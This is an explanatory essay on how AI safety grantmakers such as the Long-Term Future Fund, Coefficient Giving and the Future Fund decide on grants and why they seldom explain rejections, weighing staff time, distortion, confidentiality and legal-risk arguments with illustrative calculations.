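# How AI safety funders explain rejections and communicate with applicants

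## How AI safety grants are decided and what rejected applicants are told

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including global catastrophes. AI companies do much of this work. Researchers, students and small nonprofits outside these companies rely heavily on philanthropic grants, which they often apply for through a form. Funders reject many applicants, often without explanation.

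The public argument about how AI safety funders decide on grants and explain rejections centres on the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Coefficient Giving. The LTFF made mostly small grants and has now closed. Coefficient Giving is a much larger organisation, called Open Philanthropy until recently.

### Who gives the money

Coefficient Giving is by most accounts the largest outside funder of AI safety. According to Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site whose figures are rough, it has spent about $336 million on AI safety since 2014, including $46 million in 2023. Its typical grantee is an organisation. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, said the funder usually starts new grantees at $200,000 to $2 million a year and would rather leave smaller projects to others. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes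 a separate programme for individuals, which pays for things like a master's degree or a few months of independent study.

The LTFF operated on a much smaller scale. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good per dollar or hour. In August 2025, EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* put the usual grant at $5,000 to $100,000, open to individuals as well as charities. Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)* reports that the fund granted $6.67 million in 2023 and accepted 19.3% of applications. Its grantmakers, the people who evaluate applications and recommend or decide grants, mostly had other jobs. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) invited questions from the public, it introduced one manager as a senior researcher at a think tank and another as the head of the organisation that runs the discussion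 site LessWrong.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) no longer accepts applications, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Its managers had decided to step back, and they closed the fund because donors had trusted them in particular with the money, according to the LTFF's *Closing the LTFF*. EA Funds has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and focuses on early-stage projects in technical safety and governance. Some of the former managers still make grants part-time through two smaller vehicles, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) and Lightcone Commons.

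The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It expected to give $20–40 million across its 2026 rounds, including some for climate and animal welfare. Its previous round totalled $34.92 million, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which covers 89 recommended organisations, finds that about 86% of that money went to AI. SFF accepts charities, companies, and projects with a fiscal sponsor (a charity that receives money on a project's behalf), so an independent researcher without a sponsor cannot get a grant.

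Unlike these funders, Manifund is a website where applicants post proposals in public, as the listings on its page *Mikolaj Kniejski* show. "Regrantors" on the site give away budgets that donors have entrusted to them. Manifund is small, probably granting a few million dollars a year. Governments have also begun funding AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, and AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* sets out who may apply and how expressions of interest work.

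### One application at the Long-Term Future Fund

Suppose a researcher wanted $30,000 for six months of work on detecting deception in language models. She could apply to the LTFF at any time. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* estimated that the application would take under an hour. A guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which shared management with the LTFF, wrote in *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* that some successful applicants had spent ten minutes on theirs. The manager also encouraged people to submit half-formed plans and treat the application as the start of a dialogue.

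Some applications were rejected after a first look, without a full evaluation. This is called a desk rejection, and the usual reason is that the project is out of scope. A proposal on deception in language models would have been clearly in scope, so one grantmaker would have taken it on. The grantmaker could send the researcher questions, suggest a smaller or larger version of the project, or ask referees and specialists about her and her plan.

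ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, written by a team that had made grants at the LTFF, is the closest written account of what came next. The numbers below are the ARM Fund's, and the LTFF's may have differed. The lead grantmaker writes up the proposal's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers then read the application and the write-up and add their own scores. The grant is approved if the average passes a threshold, which is "likely" somewhere between 2.5 and 3. Specialists then check it for problems outside the managers' expertise, especially in charity law, and almost every approved grant passes.

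The threshold is one version of what grantmakers call the funding bar, the level of expected value for money that a project must reach to get funded. It is well above zero, so a project can be rejected even if every grantmaker scores it positively. If the lead grantmaker gives our researcher +4 and two colleagues give +2 and +1, her average is 2.33 and she gets no funding. Her application would be a near miss, meaning that grantmakers considered it seriously and it fell just below the bar. An average of 2.7 would clear a bar of 2.5 but not one of 3, so the same proposal could be funded or rejected depending on where the bar is set.

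This kind of vote also produces no single official reason for a rejection. The lead grantmaker's write-up records one person's view, and the colleague whose +1 pulled the average down may have had a different concern or just been less enthusiastic. Anyone who wanted to tell the researcher why she was rejected would have to work out the reasons afterwards.

*Hamp's Shortform* describes a message from EA Funds as a generic rejection with no actual feedback, followed by a link inviting the applicant to rate the experience of applying. The application was for community building, so it probably went to the EA Infrastructure Fund.

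### Coefficient Giving's route

Coefficient Giving says in *Apply for Funding* that it finds most opportunities through its own research and rarely funds unsolicited proposals. Outsiders apply mainly through standing programmes and requests for proposals, which are published calls for work on specified subjects.

A request for proposals splits the decision into stages. For Coefficient Giving's AI governance call, applicants first sent an expression of interest that was meant to take no more than an hour. Staff judged it mainly on whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk and whether the applicant had a track record and showed good strategic judgement. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, which Coefficient Giving expected to take two to six hours. An applicant met the person investigating the grant only after passing a second screening, and from then on the two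 could revise the plan and budget together.

In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical research, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million and asked applicants for 300 words to begin with. Some applicants got a "revise and resubmit" instead of a yes or a no. Even without reasons, that reply tells applicants that staff would look at a better version, which a flat refusal does not. The capacity-building team, which funds courses, fellowships and events, works more case by case. Open Philanthropy's *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team* lists written questions, a call and outside advisers as the team's usual methods.

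How much an applicant learns depends heavily on how far the application gets. Applicants who reach an investigation talk with the investigator and can often work out where the doubts lie, while those rejected at the expression of interest, after writing perhaps 300 words, receive only the refusal.

### What the funders promise in writing

Coefficient Giving gave the clearest written rule in its governance call: "We are not planning to provide feedback for [expressions of interest] in most instances." It expected a high volume and wanted to spend its limited staff time on the most promising proposals and on prompt replies. Its newest programme, Project Tailwind, seeks founders of new AI safety organisations and offers grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. In the programme's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the funder says it does not expect even to respond to every submission. It also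 automatically filters out submissions that are off topic or that its systems flag as AI-generated.

EA Funds included "Can I receive feedback on my application?" in its frequently asked questions. The guest manager quoted above told people to expect acceptance, rejection "with useful feedback", or rejection without feedback, and to treat the last as a signal to rethink and get advice elsewhere. The LTFF's practice also changed over the years.

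Most other programmes have no stated rule either way, including the one described in Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*.

| Funder and programme | Status | Feedback to declined applicants | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Funds, Long-Term Future Fund | Closed by late 2026 | Varied: some refusals came with feedback, others without | Takes no applications |
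| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Open, 2026 | No rule found | No rule found |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Closed 25 January 2026 | None on most expressions of interest | To everyone, with a target of three weeks |
| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety | Closed to new applicants in 2025 | No rule stated; some told to revise and resubmit | Two weeks expected |
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | Open, September 2026 | No rule stated | Not to every submission |
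| Coefficient Giving, career funding | Open, September 2026 | No rule stated | To everyone, with a target of six weeks |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity-building | Open, September 2026 | No rule stated | Most decisions within three months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | Deadline 22 April 2026 | No rule found | Results expected September 2026 |
| ARM Fund | Active, 2026 | No rule found | No rule found |
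| Manifund | Proposals posted publicly | No rule found | No rule found |

Applicants learn some things that the formal rules don't cover. SFF lets people edit an application after submitting it, and in *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026) an applicant recounts that an SFF evaluator called the project description too abstract while there was still time to rewrite it. Such feedback is probably more useful than the same comment after a rejection, but getting it depends on knowing an evaluator or being lucky enough to hear from one.

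### Three different complaints

Unhappy applicants tend to complain about several problems at once. Separating these complaints helps because a funder can fix one problem without fixing the others.

Hamp complained that the funder said no without saying why. Another complaint is that the criteria are unclear, either before people apply or across applications generally. Kristoffersson, in *David Kristoffersson's Quick takes*, accepted that funders cannot really write to each applicant individually and asked them for more clarity about what makes applications succeed or fail. Applicants also complain about waiting. In an August 2025 notice, issued after a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds told individuals to allow extra time for a reply, but further down the same page it still said that grants "usually" took 21 days.

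In its governance call, Coefficient Giving published detailed criteria and aimed to answer most people within a week, but gave almost nobody at the first stage a reason. On paper, it did well on the complaints about criteria and speed, and it defended not giving reasons partly by citing speed. An applicant who reads in the criteria that staff weigh track record and strategic judgement still cannot tell which of them led to the rejection.

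### Why a refusal weighs so much

An unexplained rejection is a bigger problem in AI safety than in a field with hundreds of funders, because applicants have few other places to apply and each is eligible for only some of them. Our researcher's $30,000 project is too small for most of Coefficient Giving's calls, and she cannot apply to SFF without a fiscal sponsor. That leaves the Transformative AI Fund, the ARM Fund, Manifund and perhaps the career programme. Some of the people who would have judged her application at the LTFF now judge applications at the ARM Fund, so the same person may assess her second attempt. SFF partly avoids this problem by changing its evaluators every round, and it tells applicants that new evaluators may disagree with previous ones.

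Because there are so few funders, it matters why an applicant was rejected. After a desk rejection, she should try another funder. After a near miss, it may make sense to reapply with modest changes or wait until there is more money. If the funder had serious doubts about her plan, she needs a new one, and if it doubted her ability, she might need to join an established team first. A standard rejection message doesn't tell her which of these cases applies.

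*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers philanthropy of every kind and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. EA Funds expects a similar increase and designed its new fund to help the field absorb it. If AI safety funding grows faster than the supply of good proposals, funders will probably lower their standards and fund some proposals they would now narrowly reject.

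It is much less clear that rejections will become more informative. Coefficient Giving did not reopen its governance call after January 2026, and chose to put more staff time into finding and filling gaps itself. It says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that this "active grantmaking", in which staff define a project and then recruit someone to lead it, takes much more staff time than assessing incoming applications. Larger budgets do not by themselves give staff time to write to rejected applicants, and Project Tailwind, which offers the largest sums, has made the weakest promise of a reply.

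## The funders' case that explanations cost too much time

Grantmakers who don't explain rejections usually say that writing explanations would take time away from finding and making good grants. The LTFF had offered feedback more widely but couldn't keep up, and it then relied on this argument for years.

### How the LTFF cut back its feedback

In April 2019 the fund published its reasoning for a round of grants worth about $923,000. One manager wrote that funders in effective altruism tend to give little feedback to the organisations they fund or reject, usually because they lack time. To make up for this, the manager explained the recommended grants at length, including the biggest doubts about each. Rejected applicants could learn something about the fund's preferences from these explanations, which did not cover their own proposals.

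The fund also offered feedback to individual applicants for a while. In *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*, its chair, Asya Bergal (2021), told a reader on 30 March that applicants could get one-off feedback. This surprised the reader, because the fund's rejection email cited the high volume of applications and seemed to rule out feedback. A week later Bergal corrected herself, explaining that requests had overwhelmed the managers, so they now offered feedback only on applications where a manager actively wanted to give it.

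The fund had received 129 applications in that round and desk-rejected 33. Bergal expected to fund 20 to 30 of the rest, which left around 70 people whose proposals someone had seriously evaluated and turned down. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) counted 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, while managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund. In September 2023 Linchuan Zhang, another manager, said publicly that the fund rarely gave feedback to rejected applicants and only limited feedback to successful ones, and he listed this among the things it did badly.

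The fund created some of this work itself. It had promoted itself more, encouraged people to apply and switched from three rounds a year to rolling applications. Bergal still endorsed the switch in 2023 because she thought it had brought in good grants that other funders would have missed. But making it easier to apply also gives a funder more people to reject and less time for each.

### Zhang's argument

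*Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (Zhang, 2022) makes the fullest case that explanations take too much time. Zhang published it four months after he started at the LTFF. He enjoys giving feedback and had previously urged effective altruist organisations to give it to job candidates they narrowly rejected, so he was arguing against his own inclinations.

He starts from the claim that the best grants are much better than marginal ones, even when judged in advance. He quotes Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, who thought the top tenth of her team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the bottom tenth. He also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who attributed more than half of his impact at the EA Infrastructure Fund to the best quarter of his grants. If they are right, grantmakers do the most good by finding more excellent projects and helping them go well, while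 turning a narrow rejection into a narrow acceptance achieves little.

Grantmakers are very busy, and Zhang thinks they shouldn't spend long on most decisions. In some cases he would skip an extra hour of investigation even though it would improve the use of thousands of dollars, because the hour has better uses. If that hour isn't worth spending on the decision, it's hard to see why it would be worth spending on an explanation.

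Zhang's third premise is that quick comments rarely improve a plan. Improving it enough often takes close attention and several follow-up calls. When grantmakers reject an in-scope project, it is usually because they doubt that the applicant is a good fit for the work, which is hard to fix by editing the proposal. Bergal made a similar point in 2021, when a reader suggested helping applicants improve their proposals. She thought small changes wouldn't be enough, and that managers would have to suggest new projects or work out whether the person should change career.

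Finally, even with good advice, a rejected applicant will rarely go on to have one of the fund's best projects. Zhang concludes that detailed feedback is rarely worth a grantmaker's time, with a possible exception for the top grantees. He replies to those who doubt the grantmakers' judgement that people who are bad at choosing grants are probably bad at giving advice too.

An exchange in the comments on Zhang's post illustrates the follow-up problem, in which giving feedback leads to requests for more. Vincent van der Holst, who was building a business to raise money for charity, complained that funders had rejected him about four times without feedback. Another reader, Charles He, responded with a long, blunt critique of his pitch. Van der Holst thanked him, explained that the criticised text was a half-hour introduction and not the real proposal, and asked whether he could send the full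 deck and arrange a call. The comparison with funders is imperfect, because a grantmaker would have read the real proposal.

The first premise is uncertain because it relies on ratings that grantmakers gave their own grants before the results were known. Commenters suggested having several grantmakers rate the same grants independently and checking early ratings against later results. Zhang replied that LTFF managers usually agreed about the top grants, but he thought this was partly because the fund selected people who reason alike.

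### When feedback would pay for itself

Zhang's argument amounts to a break-even condition. Feedback is worth giving when

p × G > t × W

Here p is the chance that feedback turns a rejected project into one worth funding, G is the gain if it does, t is the number of hours the feedback takes, and W is the value of a grantmaker's hour in its best other use. Zhang thinks that p and G are small, and that t and W are larger than applicants assume.

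G is the difference in value between the improved project and the project near the funding bar that would otherwise have received the money, so it is smaller than the improved project's full value. One commenter said that for a marginal grant, "making it 10% better is worth 10% of a small amount".

Consider again the researcher who wants $30,000 and narrowly misses the bar. The numbers that follow are purely illustrative. Suppose feedback takes an hour, including a colleague's check, and that a grantmaker's hour is worth as much as $1,000 of grants at the bar. There are two ways the feedback could help:

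- There is a 10% chance that it lifts the project to 10% above the bar. That would be a gain of $3,000, so it contributes $300 in expectation.
- There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it produces a top project, ten times as good per dollar as a marginal one. That would be a gain of $270,000, which contributes $270.

The total is $570, well short of the $1,000 cost, so the grantmaker should move on to the next application.

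This result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the feedback takes half an hour, it costs $500 and is just worth giving. If the chance of a top project is 3 in 1,000, the expected gain rises to $1,110 and even a full hour of feedback is worth giving. Grantmakers probably can't tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 3 in 1,000 chance. For proposals far below the bar, both chances are close to zero and Zhang's conclusion holds by a wide margin. For near misses, it could easily be right or wrong.

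The calculation also leaves out benefits other than better applications to the same funder. An applicant who learns the reason for a rejection might drop a hopeless plan or take a good one to another funder. David Reinstein, replying to Zhang, argued that comments can be useful without dramatically changing a plan, because they improve the applicant's understanding of the field. He added that a grantmaker has often read the proposal more seriously than anyone else will. A funder trying to do as much good as possible should count these benefits, though they would still have to outweigh the good the grantmaker could do by spending the hour on something else.

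Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, with an acceptance rate of 50% excluding desk rejections. That implies about 330 rejections after a real evaluation, or roughly 20 a month. Oliver Habryka, another manager, estimated in 2023 that the fund ran on the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff. Giving each of those 20 people an hour of feedback would have taken about 8% of that staff time. This is substantial but not prohibitive, unless replies and follow-up calls multiply it, as the large number of requests before April 2021 suggests they might.

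### What the LTFF would have done first

Zhang returned to the question in 2023. He wrote that in most cases the LTFF didn't give detailed reasons for rejections, and that he was a bit sad about this but thought it was probably right. With about three times the grantmaking capacity, he would have loved to give more feedback. He didn't expect it to become a priority soon, because he considered all of these more important:

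- finding a new chair, to formalise the fund's separation from Open Philanthropy
- evaluating applications faster
- having more people look at each grant
- communicating more with donors, applicants and the wider community
- giving feedback to the most promising applicants and grantees
- raising money, especially from wealthy donors
- evaluating past grants and comparing them with those of other funders
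- experimenting with active grantmaking and with new products, such as a fund only for AI safety

Applicants would probably have agreed with some of these priorities, particularly faster decisions. The list also includes feedback for the most promising applicants, so someone who narrowly missed funding might have received some. Experiments with new products less obviously deserve priority over telling the other narrowly rejected applicants what went wrong. Several items, such as fundraising and active grantmaking, could also take up almost any amount of extra staff time.

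In the same reply, Zhang recalled writing fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant some months earlier. Someone talked him out of sending it, for reasons he later thought were probably right. Since he had already written the feedback, the likelier reason for withholding it is worry about what would happen after the applicant read it, rather than lack of time. Such worries also make feedback slower to write. Commenting on Zhang's post, Shlegeris said that short reasons take little time to write, but that wording them to avoid angering anyone does take time.

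### The Future Fund's 1,600 rejections

The FTX Future Fund faced the same problem at a much larger scale. It was the grantmaking arm of a foundation financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it funded many kinds of work besides AI safety. Its first open call in 2022 drew about 1,700 applications, and the fund rejected more than 1,600 of them, almost all without feedback.

Nick Beckstead (2022), the Future Fund's head, wrote in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that the team didn't see how to give feedback well while also deciding quickly, running its regranting programme, hiring staff and reviewing its own progress. He thought feedback at that scale would need "an innovative approach". In the comments, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, called constructive feedback on thousands of applications impossible. He said the choice was between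 not making grants and leaving most applicants without much feedback.

Ferenc Huszár, a commenter, thought this was hard to reconcile with the fund's ambitions. He argued that if the fund could judge thousands of applications well enough to allocate at least $100 million a year, it must have produced many useful judgements. He suggested hiring one person to follow the decisions and turn them into feedback. Beckstead replied that the fund had given out much less than $100 million through the open call, and that complex grants often took longer than the advertised two weeks. He also wanted to make early hires slowly because they shape an organisation's culture, and expected existing staff would have to supervise the feedback closely.

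The scarce resource was the time of a few senior people, not money. Spending an hour on each of 1,600 rejections would have taken one person about 40 weeks, and the salary would have been trivial next to the fund's budget. Robert Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, added that anyone able to write helpful feedback could be evaluating more proposals instead. He guessed that proper feedback might cut an applicant's chance of funding by 30% or 50%, and said he would probably prefer a 20% chance without feedback to a 10% chance with it.

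Wiblin's higher figure looks too pessimistic for a fund like the LTFF. Feedback would halve the number of applications a fund can handle only if it took as long as all the other work on them, and the estimate above for the LTFF was 8%. His figure is more plausible for a fund that reads applications very quickly. Two people reviewed every application to the Future Fund's open call, and if each spent 15 minutes on a typical one, a half-hour explanation would double the work. A commenter called Khorton, who regularly gives feedback to more than 80 people, objected that Wiblin was exaggerating the burden and arguing against something few people had asked for. Wiblin then agreed that choosing a main reason from a list would probably be fine.

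Beckstead said the fund would revisit feedback at its next open call. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund went with it.

### Why the grantmakers were so busy

Several readers questioned why the grantmakers were short of time. One commenter on Zhang's post asked why they worked part-time if making grants was so valuable.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave different reasons over the years for not having a larger team. In December 2020 its managers were volunteers, and one of them said that the fund knew of a reasonable number of people it might like to add, but held back mainly because a larger team would be harder to coordinate. By 2023 hiring had become difficult. Bergal wrote that good candidates, especially in technical AI safety, generally wanted to concentrate on their own work. She had also struggled to persuade them, because she wasn't convinced that people doing good direct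 work should take on grantmaking as well.

A former manager, commenting on the same post, thought the fund had been recruiting from too narrow a pool and should hire people with more time and less expertise. The commenter believed a fair number of people could do the job well. On this view, the LTFF was short of time partly because it preferred busy experts. It is hard to tell from outside who is right, because less expert staff would have more time to explain decisions but might explain them less well.

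Michael Plant, another commenter, made a similar proposal to Zhang. He said that if grantmakers largely agree about the best projects, less busy people could pick nearly the same ones and have time left for feedback. Zhang agreed that this would probably be better than the status quo, but thought a funder with that extra capacity could do even more good by making more grants, advising its best grantees and seeking out new projects.

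That reply makes the time argument harder to rebut but less reassuring to applicants. If funders always prioritize the next available grant over feedback, hiring more staff won't lead to feedback until good grants run low. Consistent with this, Coefficient Giving has full-time staff but still planned to send no feedback on most expressions of interest in its AI governance call. The Transformative AI Fund also has a full-time team, so it can't use the LTFF's excuse about part-time managers either.

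### Why not send the internal notes?

In a 2024 discussion with Catherine Low, who advises EA Funds, a former government grantmaker argued that funders need a systematic record of their judgements to find their own errors and biases, and that turning this record into feedback should take little time. He wondered how funders without such a record can trust their decisions.

In *Making it easier for decision makers to give feedback*, Low (2024) broadly agrees with Zhang about the downsides of giving feedback. She replied to the former grantmaker that internal notes often need significant work before anyone can share them. Sometimes a decision also comes from several small doubts, none of them decisive alone. Listing them all could mislead the applicant into thinking that fixing one or two would be enough.

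In the discussion of Beckstead's post, a commenter called Larks described making structured estimates of each proposal's value at another grantmaker and deciding not to share them. One of the main inputs was a score for the applicants' competence, which would have been awkward to reveal when it was very low. The best proposals also scored so far above the rest that almost everyone else would have looked bad. Another reader suggested leaving out the competence score. That would avoid the awkwardness, but if Zhang is right about why most serious proposals fail, it would often omit the main reason for the rejection.

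The critic is right that a funder needs records to learn from its mistakes, but notes written for a colleague can serve that purpose and still be too short or blunt to send to an applicant. The LTFF's notes may have been especially brief, since in 2023 one manager evaluated most applications and the chair did a quick check. Rewriting notes would still be quicker than starting from nothing, and it would save the most time where one clear problem decided the case. Low thinks feedback is most useful for near misses where the grantmaker can describe a change that would probably lead to approval. In those cases p is relatively high and the explanation is short.

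### Would explanations save time later?

Van der Holst had a different objection. He had spent around 50 hours on his rejected proposals and planned to apply again within months, even though he expected another rejection. He commented on Zhang's post that if he knew the reason, he might not reapply or might send a better proposal, and either would save the grantmakers more time than a short explanation would take.

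This could be true for some applicants. Suppose that 30% of rejected applicants reapply, that an explanation would stop a third of them from doing so, and that evaluating a new application takes three hours. Each explanation would then save an average of 18 minutes of evaluation. A short note would therefore save time overall, but an hour of individual feedback would not.

The saving could be smaller. Zhang guessed that grantmakers lose little time on clearly bad proposals because they reject them quickly, so discouraging those applicants wouldn't save much. Explanations might also prompt some people to argue with the decision, or to reapply when they would otherwise have given up. The biggest savings would come from people like van der Holst, who keep submitting proposals that take substantial work to evaluate. To count these people, a funder could check its records for how many rejected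 applicants reapply and how long it spends on them the second time.

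## The funders' case that explanations can do harm

Lack of time doesn't explain cases like Zhang's unsent feedback. Funders have also argued that explanations can harm the applicant's plans, people who spoke in confidence, or the funder itself. These arguments vary a lot in strength, and several apply much more to public statements than to private letters.

### Applicants who follow the money

People can give a grantmaker's opinion more weight than it deserves because the grantmaker has money to give. In a post about how its staff deal with grantees, Open Philanthropy wrote that when staff told a grantee some activity would be good, the grantee would occasionally come back with a major proposal to do it, even if the grantee knew more about the subject and thought it was a bad idea. Zhang similarly warned that applicants who get quick feedback might change their plans too fast just because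 the person commenting controls funding.

An explanation could leave the researcher whose deception project averaged 2.33 worse off than hearing nothing. The colleague who gave it +1 might write that he would have preferred a project on monitoring AI agents, though he came up with the idea in a minute and has never run such a project. Because she has few other funders to try, she might drop the work she knows and write a monitoring proposal. If the lead grantmaker, who gave her original plan +4, likes the new one less, her average could fall.

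Open Philanthropy responded by having staff label passing thoughts as such and say that they would defer to the grantee's judgment. It also asked readers for better ways to convey this, so staff probably weren't sure that the label worked. People also took even casual interest as a reason to put a lot of work into a proposal, so investigators needed approval from decision-makers before they expressed "strong interest". A kind rejection letter carries the same risk, because an applicant told that the fund liked a lot about her project may spend another month on a version with no real chance.

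In the same post, however, Open Philanthropy said staff should make sure people knew their real chances and the criteria for the decision, because it thought unrealistic hopes and mistrust did more damage than bluntness.

The main reply to the distortion argument, which a former interviewer at the recruiting company TripleByte made to the Future Fund, is that rejected applicants who get no reason will guess at one. The funder never hears these guesses, so it can't correct them. Feedback therefore only has to be more accurate than the applicant's guess, and most of the guesses this person had heard from rejected effective altruists were very cynical. For example, Zhang writes in his own post that he often heard rumours that the LTFF didn't fund a certain cause area or location, when usually the fund just hadn't yet seen a suitable applicant there. Someone who believes such a rumour may abandon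 a good plan or never apply, which is also a distortion.

This reply works better for reasons than for advice. An applicant who is told "We doubted that you could get access to the models you need" learns something about the decision that they would otherwise have to guess. "Have you considered monitoring agents?" gives the applicant an idea they would not have had, backed by the funder's authority. A funder worried about distortion could give the reason and leave out the advice.

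### Reasons that concern the person

Zhang claims that most serious proposals fail because of the applicant or the applicant's fit with the project. In such cases, the applicant may lack general competence or be wrong for the particular project, or the fund may have vetted the applicant too poorly to know how good they are. A grantmaker who has spent a few hours on a stranger's application may not know which of these three explanations applies.

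This makes an honest explanation hard to write. The plain version is "we don't think you are good enough to do this", and the evidence for it is often thin. If the grantmaker softens it to "the project wasn't a good fit", the applicant will fix the project, which wasn't the problem. The grantmaker may also have no useful next step to suggest. Zhang gives the example of someone with a poorly scoped research project who might make an excellent operations hire or entrepreneur. Grant evaluations don't test for that, and grantmakers don't specialise in career advice.

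Such reasons are also easy to resent. An applicant can't easily check a judgment of her ability the way she can check a criticism of her budget, and arguing with it may make her look defensive. AI safety is a small field, so she will probably meet the grantmaker again. One commenter on Zhang's post warned that somebody who feels insulted might complain about the grantmaker to everyone they talk to for the next five years.

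Some applicants wanted feedback even if it hurt. Van der Holst replied that sending no feedback can be insulting too, and that "no, because..." is easier to accept than "no". Another commenter preferred slightly hurt feelings to not knowing the reasons. But people who join a discussion about feedback probably want it more than most, and it is easier to ask for blunt criticism before receiving any.

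Careful wording helps somewhat. In a discussion of hiring, a commenter advised organisations to stick to facts about specific skills, or to describe the ideal candidate and let people infer where they fell short. The commenter would leave out anything the person can't change. TripleByte described weak areas as "developing" and linked to material that could help. That approach suits programming better than strategic judgment, one of Coefficient Giving's criteria, because people can't learn strategic judgment from a tutorial.

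"We didn't see enough evidence that you could do this" would be an accurate and bearable explanation for many personal rejections, especially where the fund had vetted the person poorly. It also gives the applicant something to do, such as running a small pilot or finding an experienced collaborator. It would be misleading if the grantmaker had seen plenty of evidence and thought the person was bad at the work.

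### What other people said in confidence

Grantmakers ask referees, specialists and other funders about applicants. These people are more candid if they expect the applicant never to hear what they said. A funder that passed on their doubts would probably get blander answers next time, and might also damage a working relationship between two people in the same small field.

In 2023, Zhang wrote about adverse selection, the tendency for new donors to be offered projects that other funders have already rejected, sometimes for good reasons those funders can't share. He gave several examples, altering details and merging some cases to hide who was involved. In one, the LTFF received an application that another funder had rejected. Zhang asked that funder for help and heard about serious problems with the project lead's professional competence, in a field where competence was very important.

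The LTFF had no obvious way to explain its decision to this applicant. The details would have exposed the other funder, and even a vague mention of competence would have made the applicant wonder who had spoken to the LTFF. An applicant who has worked with only a few people, or applied to only one other funder, could probably guess.

Keeping concerns secret also makes mistakes harder to correct. In another of his cases, Zhang had minor concerns about an applicant's history and tried to investigate, but soon learned that a different grantmaker had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks. When he followed up later, he was reasonably sure that none of his worries had materialised. If the other grantmaker had been slower, the applicant might have lost the money over concerns they never had a chance to answer.

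One reader disliked the idea of grantmakers telling each other things about applicants that they wouldn't tell the applicants. Another argued that funders shouldn't share judgments too subjective to publish, because other funders might defer to them instead of making up their own minds. Zhang thought that a funder without permission to pass on what it had heard about someone's character should still share its conclusion with other funders. A funder could similarly tell the applicant that it had received information it couldn't disclose and that this had counted against the application. Many applicants would find such a letter worse than silence, since it amounts to an accusation with no details. But it would at least keep them from spending weeks rewriting a proposal that wasn't the reason for the rejection.

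Confidential reasons probably account for only a small share of rejections. Zhang chose his examples partly because they involved serious risks, and he said the LTFF mainly rejected projects because the expected results didn't justify the cost. A grantmaker at Manifund said in the comments that 97% of the time they would be happy to share their thoughts with the applicant and everyone else. The figure is surely a rough estimate, and Manifund is unusually public, but the comment suggests that most reasons for rejection aren't confidential.

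If a funder explained every rejection except the few confidential cases, a missing explanation would still reveal that somebody had said something in confidence. The funder could avoid this by explaining only some of its ordinary rejections, such as near misses where one problem was decisive, so that an explanation could be missing for several reasons.

### Angry applicants and lawsuits

At the Future Fund, Beckstead worried about harm to the funder. Most of the people it rejected were strangers from outside effective altruism. He thought that badly worded feedback would let angry applicants play "gotcha" on Twitter or threaten to sue. The chance was small for any one letter, but he pointed out that it added up over thousands of letters.

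If each letter independently has a probability p of causing such an incident, the chance of at least one incident among n letters is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the Future Fund's 1,600 rejections and to the LTFF's roughly 330. The probabilities per letter are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Chance of an incident per letter | At least one in 330 letters | At least one in 1,600 letters |
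|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 28% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 2% |

Beckstead's arithmetic is right, but the chance of at least one incident is a poor guide to whether feedback is worth sending, because the benefits also add up over thousands of letters. Leaving staff time aside, an explanation is worth sending when its average benefit is greater than p × C, where p is the chance that it causes an incident and C is the cost of an incident, however many letters the funder sends. If p is 1 in 1,000 and an explanation does $100 worth of good on average, it is worth sending unless an incident would cost more than $100,000.

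Scale does matter if one incident could be ruinous, or if a prominent fund attracts more hostile attention per letter. The Future Fund had some reason to worry about both, since its money came from a famous billionaire, while the LTFF had less reason. Also, p should include only the extra risk of giving reasons, because unexplained rejections make people angry too, and some of them post about it, as Hamp did.

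The best evidence on the size of the risk comes from TripleByte. According to Y Combinator's *Hiring Engineers with Ammon Bartram*, the company gave software engineers a full interview and matched those who passed with startups. The former interviewer told Beckstead that TripleByte gave every candidate feedback, however badly they had done, and that fears of lawsuits and PR disasters proved much overblown, even at a massive scale. No lawyer had checked the feedback emails, which combined prewritten text with the interviewer's own comments.

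This is one person's recollection, without a count of letters or complaints. If a company sends N letters without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If TripleByte sent 10,000 emails without an incident, for example, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would give a funder sending 1,600 letters a 38% chance of at least one incident. TripleByte's experience is therefore good evidence that incidents are rare, but much weaker evidence that a large funder would never have one.

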